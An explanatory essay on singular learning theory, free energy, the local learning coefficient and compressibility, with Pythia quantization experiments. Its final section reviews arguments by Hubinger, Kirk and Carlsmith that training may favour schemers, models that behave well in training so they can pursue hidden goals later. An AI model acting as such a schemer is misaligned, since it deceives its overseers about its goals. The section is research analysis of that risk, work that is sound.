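# Bayesian free energy as description length, and what it implies for simplicity arguments about learned goals

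## Free energy, the learning coefficient and the question about goals

Bayesian free energy measures how well a whole class of statistical models explains a set of data, and statisticians use it to choose between models. It is also the length of the data under a code built from the entire class. For neural networks, the part of the free energy that accounts for complexity depends on a number called the learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since around 2000. AI safety researchers now use both quantities in arguments about which goals a trained system is likely to have.

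### Probabilities as code lengths

Suppose a sender transmits a stream made up of four symbols, which occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two bits per symbol would be enough, but the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, assigned in that order, average only 1.75 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. The length of each codeword equals minus the base-2 logarithm of its symbol's probability.

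This holds in general. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that any probability distribution over sequences of data defines a code of this kind, in which a sequence with probability p gets a codeword of length −log p, and that any such code defines a distribution. (Rounding up to whole bits adds less than one bit to the entire message.) The correspondence holds because codeword lengths are constrained. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the sum of 2 to the power −length over all the codewords cannot exceed one, so a short codeword for one outcome forces longer codewords for the rest.

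From here on, logarithms are natural unless the text mentions bits, so lengths are in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model's loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to the data, which is a code length per sample. The population loss is the expected loss on fresh data. If the data follow one distribution and the code comes from another, the expected excess length per sample is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only when they match.

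### Evidence and free energy

A model class is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of the parameters. The class might contain everything that one network architecture can compute. A prior φ(w) spreads probability over the parameters before any data arrive. The Bayesian evidence is the probability that the class gives to the data, averaged over all parameters according to the prior, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

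Zₙ = ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw,  Fₙ = −log Zₙ

The posterior at w is the prior φ(w) times the probability of the data given w, divided by Zₙ. An outcome with probability Zₙ has code length −log Zₙ, so the free energy, −log Zₙ, is the length of the data under a code that averages over all parameters, weighted by the prior.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand, and ten tosses give seven heads. The evidence for that exact sequence is 1/1320, so the free energy is 7.19 nats. A code for a fair coin would need 6.93 nats. A code for a bias of 0.7, the best fit in hindsight, would need only 6.11, but the receiver would have to know that bias in advance. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the free energy is 614.2 nats, while the fair-coin code needs 693.1 and the best-fit code needs 610.9. The code built from the whole class of biases, whose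 length is the free energy, is now 3.3 nats longer than the best-fit code, compared with 1.1 at ten tosses. The difference grew by 2.2 nats while the data grew a hundredfold, which is close to half the logarithm of 100.

### Watanabe's formula

For the coin, then, the cost of not knowing the parameter grows roughly as ½ log n. Watanabe's theorem covers much more complicated models. In the form that Watanabe (2012) gives in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, it reads

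Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here w₀ is a parameter with the lowest possible population loss, and Lₙ(w₀) is its loss on the n samples. The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. The last term varies randomly with the sample but does not grow with n. The terms differ greatly in size. At a million samples, the first term is a million times Lₙ(w₀), while log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6.

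The λ log n term can also be understood as the total excess loss from predicting while still learning. A Bayesian learner can encode the data one sample at a time, predicting each from the posterior so far. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that the expected loss on the next sample equals the increase in expected free energy, and that after n samples this loss exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n. The sum λ/1 + λ/2 + ... + λ/n is about λ log n, so a learner using a model class with a smaller λ accumulates less excess loss.

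The theorem requires that the log-probabilities be analytic functions of the parameters (smooth enough to equal their own power series), that the parameters lie in a bounded region, and that the sampling noise in the loss shrink along with the excess loss. The last condition holds when the model class contains the true distribution. It does not hold in general when the class lacks the true distribution and the best parameters are degenerate. Lau, Furman and colleagues write in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) derives terms missing from the standard formula for the case where several different distributions tie for best.

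### Counting the good parameters

Both λ and m describe a volume. Fix a tolerance ε and collect all the parameters whose population loss lies within ε of the best. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior that they occupy. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The learning coefficient is the exponent, so it determines how fast the supply of near-optimal parameters runs out as the standard tightens. The multiplicity adds a slower logarithmic correction, which vanishes when m is 1.

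Suppose, for example, that the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1. The good parameters form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can take any value in its range. The good parameters then form a strip of width 2√ε running the whole length of the square, and λ falls to 1/2. For a single parameter with excess loss w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, so w can be up to ε^(1/4) from zero on either side, and λ = 1/4. The table also includes two products, and it gives the share of parameters in each case whose loss is within 0.0001 of the best, under a uniform prior.

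| Excess loss | Parameters | λ | m | Share within 0.0001 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 19% |

Volumes also correspond to code lengths, because specifying a region that fills a fraction V of the parameter space takes a code of length −log V. When the tolerance is already small and m is 1, halving it multiplies the volume by 2 to the power −λ, which adds λ bits to the code. Each halving adds one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for the w⁴ valley. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the learning coefficient this way, as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter twice as close to the truth. The next section covers how this description of the parameters combines with a description of the data.

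A rough argument shows why this exponent reappears in the free energy. In the evidence, a parameter with excess loss K is weighted by about e^(−nK) relative to the best parameter. This weight stays near one while K is below 1/n and soon becomes negligible above it. The evidence is therefore roughly e^(−nLₙ(w₀)) multiplied by V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm and substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives Watanabe's formula term by term.

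The argument skips the two hard parts, measuring the volume where the set of best parameters crosses itself and controlling the sampling noise there. Watanabe handles both with a theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers. If a coordinate appears in the loss with power 2k, and the change of coordinates multiplies volume by the coordinate's absolute value to the power h, that coordinate contributes (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these numbers. For w⁴ no change is needed, so h = 0, 2k = 4 and λ = 1/4. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²), where the bracket never vanishes, and the volume factor is |u₁|. So h = 1, 2k = 2 and λ = 1, which agrees with the disc calculation.

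### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics deals with models that behave like the disc. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes, is positive in every direction. The excess loss is then quadratic in all d directions near the single best parameter. The good parameters fill an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε and a volume of order ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. With these values, Watanabe's formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and which penalises a model by ½ log n for each parameter. In coding terms, n samples determine a parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes about ½ log n nats.

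A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. This freedom to change parameters with little or no change in loss is called degeneracy, and it replaces the bottom of the bowl with a curve or a surface. Watanabe notes that models with layers or hidden variables, including mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models, are generally singular.

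Parameter counting fails here because λ depends on the data as well as the model. For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output computes a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). It has three parameters, so the classical value of λ would be 3/2. If the true relationship has a nonzero slope, the best parameters form a curve, the loss rises quadratically in the two remaining directions, and λ = 1. If the true output is unrelated to the inputs, the excess loss is proportional to a²(b₁² + b₂²). The network can then fit by setting either a or both b's to zero, and λ drops to 1/2. For the same network, the simpler true function has a lower λ because more parameter settings produce it.

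In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) describe the learning coefficient λ as an effective parameter count. The description is apt, but the count need not be a whole number. One small neural network that Watanabe works through has three parameters and λ = 3/4. Exact values are scarce for larger networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) credits earlier work with finding the learning coefficients for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, and derives upper bounds for three-layer networks.

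As long as the prior gives positive density to the best parameters, its exact shape affects only the bounded term of the free energy. But a prior that vanishes at the singular points can change the learning coefficient λ. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, does vanish there. With it, λ is at least d/2 for a singular model, so degeneracy no longer lowers λ below its value for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

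### The local learning coefficient

So far λ has described a whole model class at its lowest possible loss. A trained network is one setting of the weights, and its loss may be well above the global minimum. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum, and that the theory must be generalised for real networks.

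The local learning coefficient (LLC) is one such generalisation. Lau and colleagues take a parameter w* that has the lowest population loss in some small ball around it, and measure how the volume of parameters in the ball with loss within ε of that minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. The LLC of w* is the exponent of ε. Murfet gives an example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a conversation with Filan. If the loss near one solution looks like a sum of ten squares in ten variables, that solution has an LLC of 5. If the loss near another looks like a sum of only eight squares, it stays constant in two directions and the LLC is 4.

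The LLC is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of variables, unlike measures based on the curvature of the loss. The free energy expansion also holds when the evidence integral is restricted to the neighbourhood of w*, with the loss and LLC of w* in place of the global values, provided that no equally good parameter nearby is more degenerate. The posterior probability of a neighbourhood is its share of the total evidence, so if two neighbourhoods have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC gains posterior probability relative to the other as data accumulate.

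Researchers estimate the LLC of a large network because they cannot compute it by hand. They sample weights from a flattened version of the posterior, using gradient steps with added noise and a pull that keeps the weights near w*. They then measure how far the average loss of these samples exceeds the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by n/log n to get the estimate. A small difference means that the solution is degenerate and its LLC is low. Lau and colleagues found the method accurate on deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known from theory. They conjecture that the quantity it targets equals the LLC under certain conditions on the strength of the pull, but leave the exact conditions to later work.

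### Bayesian learning, trained networks and goals

This theory describes Bayesian learning, in which a posterior over every possible parameter shifts as samples arrive. Engineers instead train a single network, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, says the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis, with some theoretical and experimental support, that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours.

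Many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In an example that Levine retells, a coin was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level during training, and the agent learned to move right rather than to reach the coin. Some researchers argue that training favours the simplest goal that fits the training behaviour, which may not be the one the developers wanted. Free energy seems to give "simplest" an exact meaning.

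## The learning coefficient as a measure of compressibility

The code in the previous section averages over every parameter. A sender can instead transmit data in two parts, first describing one model and then sending the data in the code that model defines. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that makes the whole message shortest, which is called the minimum description length principle. A more detailed model shortens the second part by fitting the data better, but it takes longer to describe.

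*The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, an online notebook, explains that the MDL rule amounts to maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity. It also notes that someone has to choose the code for the models, which is a reason for caution because a model that is short in one code can be long in another.

### Flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the principle to neural networks in 1997. If the loss barely changes when the weights move, the sender can round the weights coarsely and describe them in few bits. In this sense, a network at a wide, flat minimum of the loss is simpler than one at a narrow minimum.

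The classical measure of the valley's width assumes a regular model, where the volume law has the exponent d/2 at every minimum (d is the number of parameters). As Lau and colleagues explain, the volume law then differs between minima only in its constant factor, which depends on the curvature. In a neural network, the curvature is zero in some directions, so the formula fails.

Suppose two weights in series, a and b, must multiply to 1, and the excess loss is (ab − 1)². The excess loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so one of the two curvatures is zero at each point on it, and the classical formula gives an infinite volume. Adding the curvatures instead of multiplying them avoids the infinity, but the sum is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function. The LLC is 1/2 at both points.

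### A two-part code for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues constructed a two-part code that does not need the regularity assumption. The sender and the receiver share an architecture, but only the sender has seen the data. Exact weights would take infinitely many bits to send, so the two agree beforehand on a finite grid of distributions:

1. They choose a tolerance ε and a finite set of distributions from the model class, so that every distribution in the class has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε from some member of the set.
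2. For each grid distribution they work out V, the share of the parameter space that produces distributions within ε of it. Its codeword has length −log V.
3. Once the data arrive, the sender finds the distribution in the class that fits them best and transmits the codeword of a grid distribution close to it.
4. The sender encodes the data with that grid distribution.

Compare this message with one from a sender who knows the true distribution. The excess has two sources: the codeword, which costs −log V, and the use of a slightly wrong distribution, which costs about ε on each of the n samples. By the volume law, −log V is roughly λ log(1/ε). The total is then about λ log(1/ε) + nε, which is smallest when ε = λ/n. A tolerance much finer than 1/n is wasteful, because with n samples even the best-fitting distribution is typically about 1/n away from the truth. With ε set to a constant divided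 by n, the excess length is

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

These are the complexity terms in Watanabe's free energy formula, so a code that selects one distribution and a code that averages over all of them have the same length, up to a bounded number of nats.

For the coin from the previous section, the two-part code is nearly as short as the averaging code. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, λ is 1/2 and the best tolerance is 0.0005 nats per toss. The bias in the message can be off by about 0.0145 in either direction at this tolerance, so its codeword covers 2.9% of the possible biases and is 3.5 nats long. Rounding the bias adds at most 0.5 nats to the encoded data. The two-part message is thus at most 4.0 nats longer than the best-fit code, while the averaging code is 3.3 nats longer.

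For a region of parameters with loss L and learning coefficient λ, the free energy on n data points is nL + λ log n to leading order. This determines how much posterior probability Bayesian learning assigns to the region, and it is also the length of a message that transmits the data using that region. This match is the strongest argument for treating learning, compression and low free energy as one thing. Bayesian learning also favors simple models without an added preference for them, because regions with smaller λ have more parameter volume near their minimum loss.

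That preference depends on the architecture. A hypothesis has a short codeword if it fills a large part of the network's parameter space. In the three-parameter linear network of the previous section, λ is 1/2 when the output is unrelated to the inputs and 1 when it has a slope. At a million samples, the codewords are about 6.9 and 13.8 nats long, to leading order. A network that stores the two slopes directly as parameters computes exactly the same functions, but its λ is 1 in both cases, so the zero function no longer has a shorter codeword.

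So the architecture determines which code to use, which was the question in the notebook, but engineers choose the architecture. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* describes the lack of a principled, universal measure of complexity as the main difficulty in applying minimum description length to transformers, the networks behind current language models. One candidate is program length, which is defined relative to a fixed universal computer instead of a network.

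The theorem also requires the model class to contain the true distribution, every outcome to have at least some fixed positive probability, and the samples to be independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the last condition a severe weakness for language, where each word depends on the words before it. They partly address this by counting an entire context window, the text that a model processes at once, as a single sample.

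### From code lengths to rounded weights

Engineers who compress a network usually quantize it, which means storing each weight at lower precision; they do not send distributions from a grid. Urdshals and colleagues connect quantization to the LLC with a less formal argument.

Divide the range of each weight into intervals of width h. The parameter space then consists of small cubes with volume h^d. Rounding is safe if the cube around the trained weights lies inside the basin, meaning the region where the loss exceeds its minimum by at most ε. As a stand-in for this requirement, they ask only that the cube be no larger in volume than the basin:

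h^d ≤ ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The number of intervals per weight is proportional to 1/h, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits per weight. Solving for h gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For a regular model, λ/d is 1/2, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes about five bits per weight. If λ is a tenth as large, the rule gives about half a bit per weight.

The volume condition is much weaker than the requirement it replaces. Suppose the excess loss is w₁², so that w₂ has no effect, both weights lie between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The basin is then a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square of the same area has sides of 0.2, which corresponds to 10 intervals, or 3.3 bits, per weight. But that square extends beyond the strip on both sides, where the excess loss reaches 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A square that fits inside the strip requires 100 intervals, or 6.6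 bits, per weight.

The rule does give the right total of 6.6 bits for the two weights together. A sender who used all of them on w₁ and none on w₂ would stay within the tolerance. The rule describes what a compressor could achieve by matching its precision to the shape of the basin. But on an even grid with strict containment, the steepest direction determines the number of bits, however many free directions there are.

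### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a suite of open language models that were all trained on the same data in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and studied checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of each model from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. They left out later checkpoints because the original runs appeared unstable.

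For each checkpoint, they clamped the weights to a range from −m to m and rounded them to evenly spaced values, choosing m to minimize the rounded model's loss. Then they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats per token. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply near it, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. But the volume law holds as ε goes to zero, and 0.5 nats is not small. An increase of that size divides the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 1.65.

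Over a large part of training, the critical number of levels rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits had an R² of about 0.98 or higher, where 1 is a perfect fit, but each model's fit used only a limited range of checkpoints. At step 90,000, the quantization method failed completely on the models with 14 and 70 million parameters. A cruder method, which sets m to the largest weight in the model, produced the same upward trend with worse fits.

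The plots do not quite match the rule. Under the rule, the logarithm of the number of levels should grow linearly with the LLC, but the results section reports that the number of levels itself does. The two relations can both look linear over a narrow range, but they diverge as the range widens.

The numbers are harder to reconcile. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, and if the largest model's were 500, the rule at a tolerance of 0.5 would give 500 bits for the entire network of 6.9 billion weights. The rule drops a constant from the volume law that could account for several bits per weight in so large a network, but the slope is also far off. Raising the LLC by 100 should add only about a hundred-millionth of a bit per weight, which no experiment could detect. The experiments support the claim that checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC are harder to compress, but they don't support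 the rule with these estimates put into it.

The same pattern was weaker for other forms of compression. Factorization reduces the number of parameters by replacing a weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices. The fraction of parameters that had to remain mostly rose with the LLC, but it levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Urdshals and colleagues also added random noise to the weights. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. The relation was less clear when the noise had the same size for every weight, probably because the weights changed in size during training. In a pruning experiment, the researchers randomly deleted attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps. They did not compare the resulting curves with the LLC because the curves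 were so irregular.

### Training time and the learning rate

In the Pythia models with 160 million parameters or more, the LLC rises smoothly with training, so anything else that rises smoothly would correlate with it. The plots of critical levels against training step look much like the plots against the LLC. A high R² within one run therefore cannot show that the LLC limits compression.

The amount of data is one alternative. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that the damage from quantization grows with the number of training tokens per parameter, with all three quantization methods it tested. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that such results largely reflect the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. They examined SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model whose developers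 held the learning rate constant for about ten trillion tokens before lowering it. Its quantization error rose quickly at the start, stayed fairly level through the constant phase, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They also trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all had similar quantization errors after the learning rate had come down.

Pythia's learning rate declines gradually over the run, so we can't use its checkpoints to separate the two explanations. But the learning rate may well act through the LLC. In Lau and colleagues' experiments on an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower LLC estimates. Estimating the LLC throughout the SmolLM3 run would be a good test. If the LLC measures what limits compression, it should be nearly flat for most of those ten trillion tokens and then jump.

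A network can also tolerate rounding because its later layers counteract errors from earlier ones, which has little to do with spare weights. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares pretrained language models with randomly initialised ones whose weights have closely matched rounding errors. In the pretrained models, the error that each layer adds tends to oppose the error it receives from earlier layers, so the total grows slowly. This error correction makes a network compressible without making its computation any shorter.

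### Why the LLC rises during training

The LLC rises even though learning favours low values, because the free energy contains both nL and λ log n, and the first term grows much faster with n. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another and an LLC 100 higher. With 10,000 samples, its better fit lowers the free energy by 100 nats but its extra complexity adds 921, so the simpler solution has the lower free energy. Above about 117,000 samples, the more complex solution has the lower free energy. At a million, its better fit lowers the free energy by 10,000 nats and its extra complexity adds only 1,382.

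With enough data, a Bayesian learner favors a more complex solution if it lowers the loss, and a language model still has many regularities to learn. Singular learning theory explains such shifts to more complex solutions for a Bayesian learner that receives more and more samples. In gradient descent, however, the number of steps grows while the dataset may stay the same. Urdshals and colleagues point to experiments, including one on a toy network, in which the loss fell and the LLC rose during gradient descent too, but they describe these results as empirical and lacking a mature theory to explain them.

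The LLC can also fall during training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and learns to handle new ones only much later. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime and averaged the results over 100 random starting points. The LLC estimate climbed to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on the training pairs barely changed and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with a measure based on compression. Networks without regularization, which never generalized, stayed at high complexity.

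This is better evidence for the link between the LLC and compressibility than a straight line in a Pythia plot, even though it comes from much smaller networks. Both measures fall while training continues, so a shared upward drift cannot explain their agreement.

The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive are less conclusive than their curves. They calculate the LLC of the memorising solution with the first layer frozen, and the LLC of the generalising solution with all weights free. For the same number of distinct hidden units, the generalising value is about three times the upper bound for the memorising one. The generalising network has the lower LLC only if it effectively uses a small fraction of its units, which they allow for but do not derive. The main evidence that generalising solutions have a lower LLC is therefore the drop observed in the curves.

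### How far to trust an LLC estimate

All of these results use estimates of the LLC, because nobody knows the true value for a large transformer. The only known exact method resolves the singularities of the loss, as Watanabe's proof does. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes this as intractable in general. The estimates come from the sampling method in the previous section and depend on how the researcher sets up the sampler.

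Two of the settings are the factor nβ, which multiplies the loss, and the strength γ of the pull towards the trained weights. Their effect is easy to calculate for one direction in which the loss rises as ½hw². That direction should contribute 1/2 to the LLC. A sampler that has run long enough to settle down records

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With these settings, a direction with curvature h = 10 counts for half of what it should, and one with h = 0.1 counts for about 1%. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the same nβ but γ = 0.01, so a direction counts for half at a curvature of about 0.0003 instead of 10. LLC values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

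The strong pull may partly explain why networks with billions of weights get estimates in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves list as unrealistic. It also suggests a modest reading of their main result. Coarse rounding does the most damage in steep directions, which are the directions this estimator counts, so the damage and the estimate could track each other closely even if the estimate were far from the true LLC.

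Theory is little help in choosing the settings. The only theoretically justified value of β, 1/log n, did not give stable estimates on Pythia. The samplers are also not guaranteed to converge. Existing convergence proofs generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed the usual limits.

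Those networks have known LLCs, so Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to compare five samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the standard sampler's runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. Samplers that adapt the step to each weight were accurate over a wider range and ranked pairs of networks correctly more often. The adaptive samplers still overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, and the standard sampler underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. On a small language model, the standard sampler could return plausible but wrong values with no sign of an error, while the best adaptive sampler failed visibly when the step was too large.

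Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler and kept its settings fixed across the checkpoints of each model. Comparing checkpoints within a run is therefore safer than comparing results between models or papers, but it still assumes that any bias stays about the same as training proceeds.

The theory is also limited to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Urdshals and colleagues write that it does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the later stages in which developers shape how a model behaves. Compressibility can still be measured in these stages. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded SmolLM3's weights to three bits after each stage. The damage from rounding grew considerably with general reasoning training, then shrank through supervised fine-tuning and a final stage of training on preferences.

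## The view that free energy favours simple unintended goals

A preference for compressible solutions is a safety problem if models with unintended goals are more compressible than models with the intended one. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they probably are. Hubinger's argument does not use free energy, but *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a related argument that does.

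### Three ways to pass the same training

Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In the video game with the coin, for instance, the developers could move the coin around until an agent that just runs to the right fails. Three kinds of model would still pass. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has a different goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. All three behave identically in training, so they fit the data equally well, and which one training produces depends on what else it favours.

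One thing it may favour is simplicity, which Hubinger defines as the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm. The argument divides this length into three parts:

complexity of the model = complexity of its world model + complexity of its optimization procedure + complexity of its goal

The world model is everything the model knows about how the world works, and the optimization procedure is how it finds actions to achieve a goal. All three kinds of model have to understand the same world and solve the same tasks, so Hubinger treats these two parts as the same across all three, with only the goal differing.

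Hubinger then compares the simplest goal in each class. If a goal that takes k bits to specify has a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power −k, each extra bit halves its probability, so the simplest goal is a reasonable guide to the whole class. An internally aligned model has to store the entire training objective. A corrigibly aligned model has to store a reference that picks out the right thing in every training situation, which can be hard. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. That rule is short, but it fails if a human raised the duckling, and a rule that handles such cases is longer. A schemer needs only some goal that extends far into the future, such as collecting gold coins forever. Any such goal gives it a reason to pass training, so the simplest one is enough.

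The description length of the schemer's goal therefore stays fixed whatever the developers ask for, while the other two description lengths grow with the complexity of the request. If the training objective is complex enough, the schemer is the simplest of the three. By the same reasoning, Hubinger worries less about models trained only to predict text, because prediction is a simple objective.

This argument applies if training reaches much the same simple solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger calls this low path dependence, leans slightly towards thinking it holds, and makes a separate case for schemers if the path does matter. Speed counts against schemers, because they must reason from their own goal to the training objective before acting on it. But Hubinger doubts that a preference for fast algorithms would survive competition between developers. On one translation task, the smallest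 language models that could fit the training data did worst on new data, which Hubinger takes as a sign that selecting for little computation leads to poor generalisation.

Hubinger measures any advantage for schemers in bits. A modest change to training might be enough to cancel an advantage of 10 bits, but an advantage of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. In the talk, Hubinger leaves open which figure is closer to the truth.

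### Where the schemer keeps the training objective

In a reply to the talk, Robert Kirk, a PhD student working on reinforcement learning, objected that a schemer also has to represent the training objective, because it must aim for what training rewards in order to pass training as a means to something else. If this makes its world model larger than the aligned model's, the two world models no longer cancel out in the comparison. If every model represents the objective anyway, the aligned model's goal only needs to point to that representation, and the pointer might be as short as the schemer's goal.

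When Kirk raised the point again under a follow-up post, *Sticky goals* (2022), Hubinger answered by distinguishing a network's weights, which training adjusts, from its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. A schemer can work out what training rewards whenever it runs, so it needs the pointer only in its activations, whereas an aligned model needs it in its weights because the pointer is its goal. Kirk replied that an aligned model could store the goal of doing whatever the training process incentivises, then work out what that is with the same reasoning the schemer uses. Such a goal does not seem to need a longer description than a goal about gold coins.

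After talking with Hubinger, Kirk agreed with the original argument in the special case where training has low path dependence and only simplicity matters. The world model might then contain little more than the laws of physics, and the network would deduce everything else while running. Hubinger argued that the only very simple goals known to produce good training behaviour in this setting are arbitrary ones, held by a network that realises deception and power help to achieve them. An aligned goal would have to spell out the training objective in full, because the weights would contain no concept of it to point to.

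Current language models, by contrast, store many human concepts in their weights, and they could not derive these from physics for every word they produce. Kirk's original objection therefore still applies to them, and the simplicity argument needs a version in which every model may use pointers.

### Pointing at the cheapest concept

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a case in which every candidate model already represents honesty, reward, pleasure and anything else it could pursue. Each model's goal is then a pointer to one of these concepts. A pointer to a complex concept need not be longer than a pointer to a simple one, because an instruction such as "go for that" can be equally short whatever "that" refers to. Still, some concepts may take less information to turn into goals than others.

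As a toy example, Carlsmith imagines concepts stored in a numbered database, where lower numbers take fewer bits to write. If the specified goal is at location 12,634 and reward is at location 35,364, any concept in the first hundred locations that would motivate scheming takes fewer bits to point to than either. A schemer can point to whichever suitable concept takes the fewest bits, whereas an aligned model has to point to one particular concept or an equivalent.

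Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to run the simplicity argument, although the gain in simplicity may be very small. Kirk's objection does not affect this version, because it assumes that every model represents the training objective and compares only the complexity added by turning a concept into a goal. But it still depends on Hubinger's division of a model into parts. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning could take up extra parameters. Kirk had a similar doubt about goals that extend far into the future, since they require a world model and planning procedure that can handle the long term.

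The argument also leads to a prediction that Carlsmith finds doubtful. If training selects strongly for simple goals and the path does not matter, the result should be the simplest possible long-term goal, even if it has nothing to do with the training. If that goal were maximising hydrogen, an agent trained entirely on gold coins would end up wanting hydrogen. A defender could reply that concepts become simpler to point to when training uses them heavily, which would keep the goal closer to gold coins. But training uses the specified goal especially heavily, so by the same reasoning the intended goal would become simpler to point to as well.

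### The posterior odds of two solutions

Hubinger and Carlsmith leave open how much simplicity matters relative to performance in training. For a Bayesian learner, free energy determines this trade-off. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a region U of parameter space around a simple but misaligned solution u, and a region V around a complex but aligned solution v. The training data specify aligned behaviour, so v has the lower loss.

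The posterior log-odds of U over V are the free energy of V minus that of U. With nL + λ log n for each region, this gives

log [p(U)/p(V)] ≈ Δλ · log n − ΔL · n

Here Δλ = λ(v) − λ(u) is the extra complexity of the aligned solution, and ΔL = L(u) − L(v) is the extra loss of the misaligned one. Both are positive. The log-odds favour the misaligned region as long as

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

The left side grows with n, so the inequality eventually fails. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that with enough data we "get what we asked for". We may get a simplification of what we asked for if there is less data.

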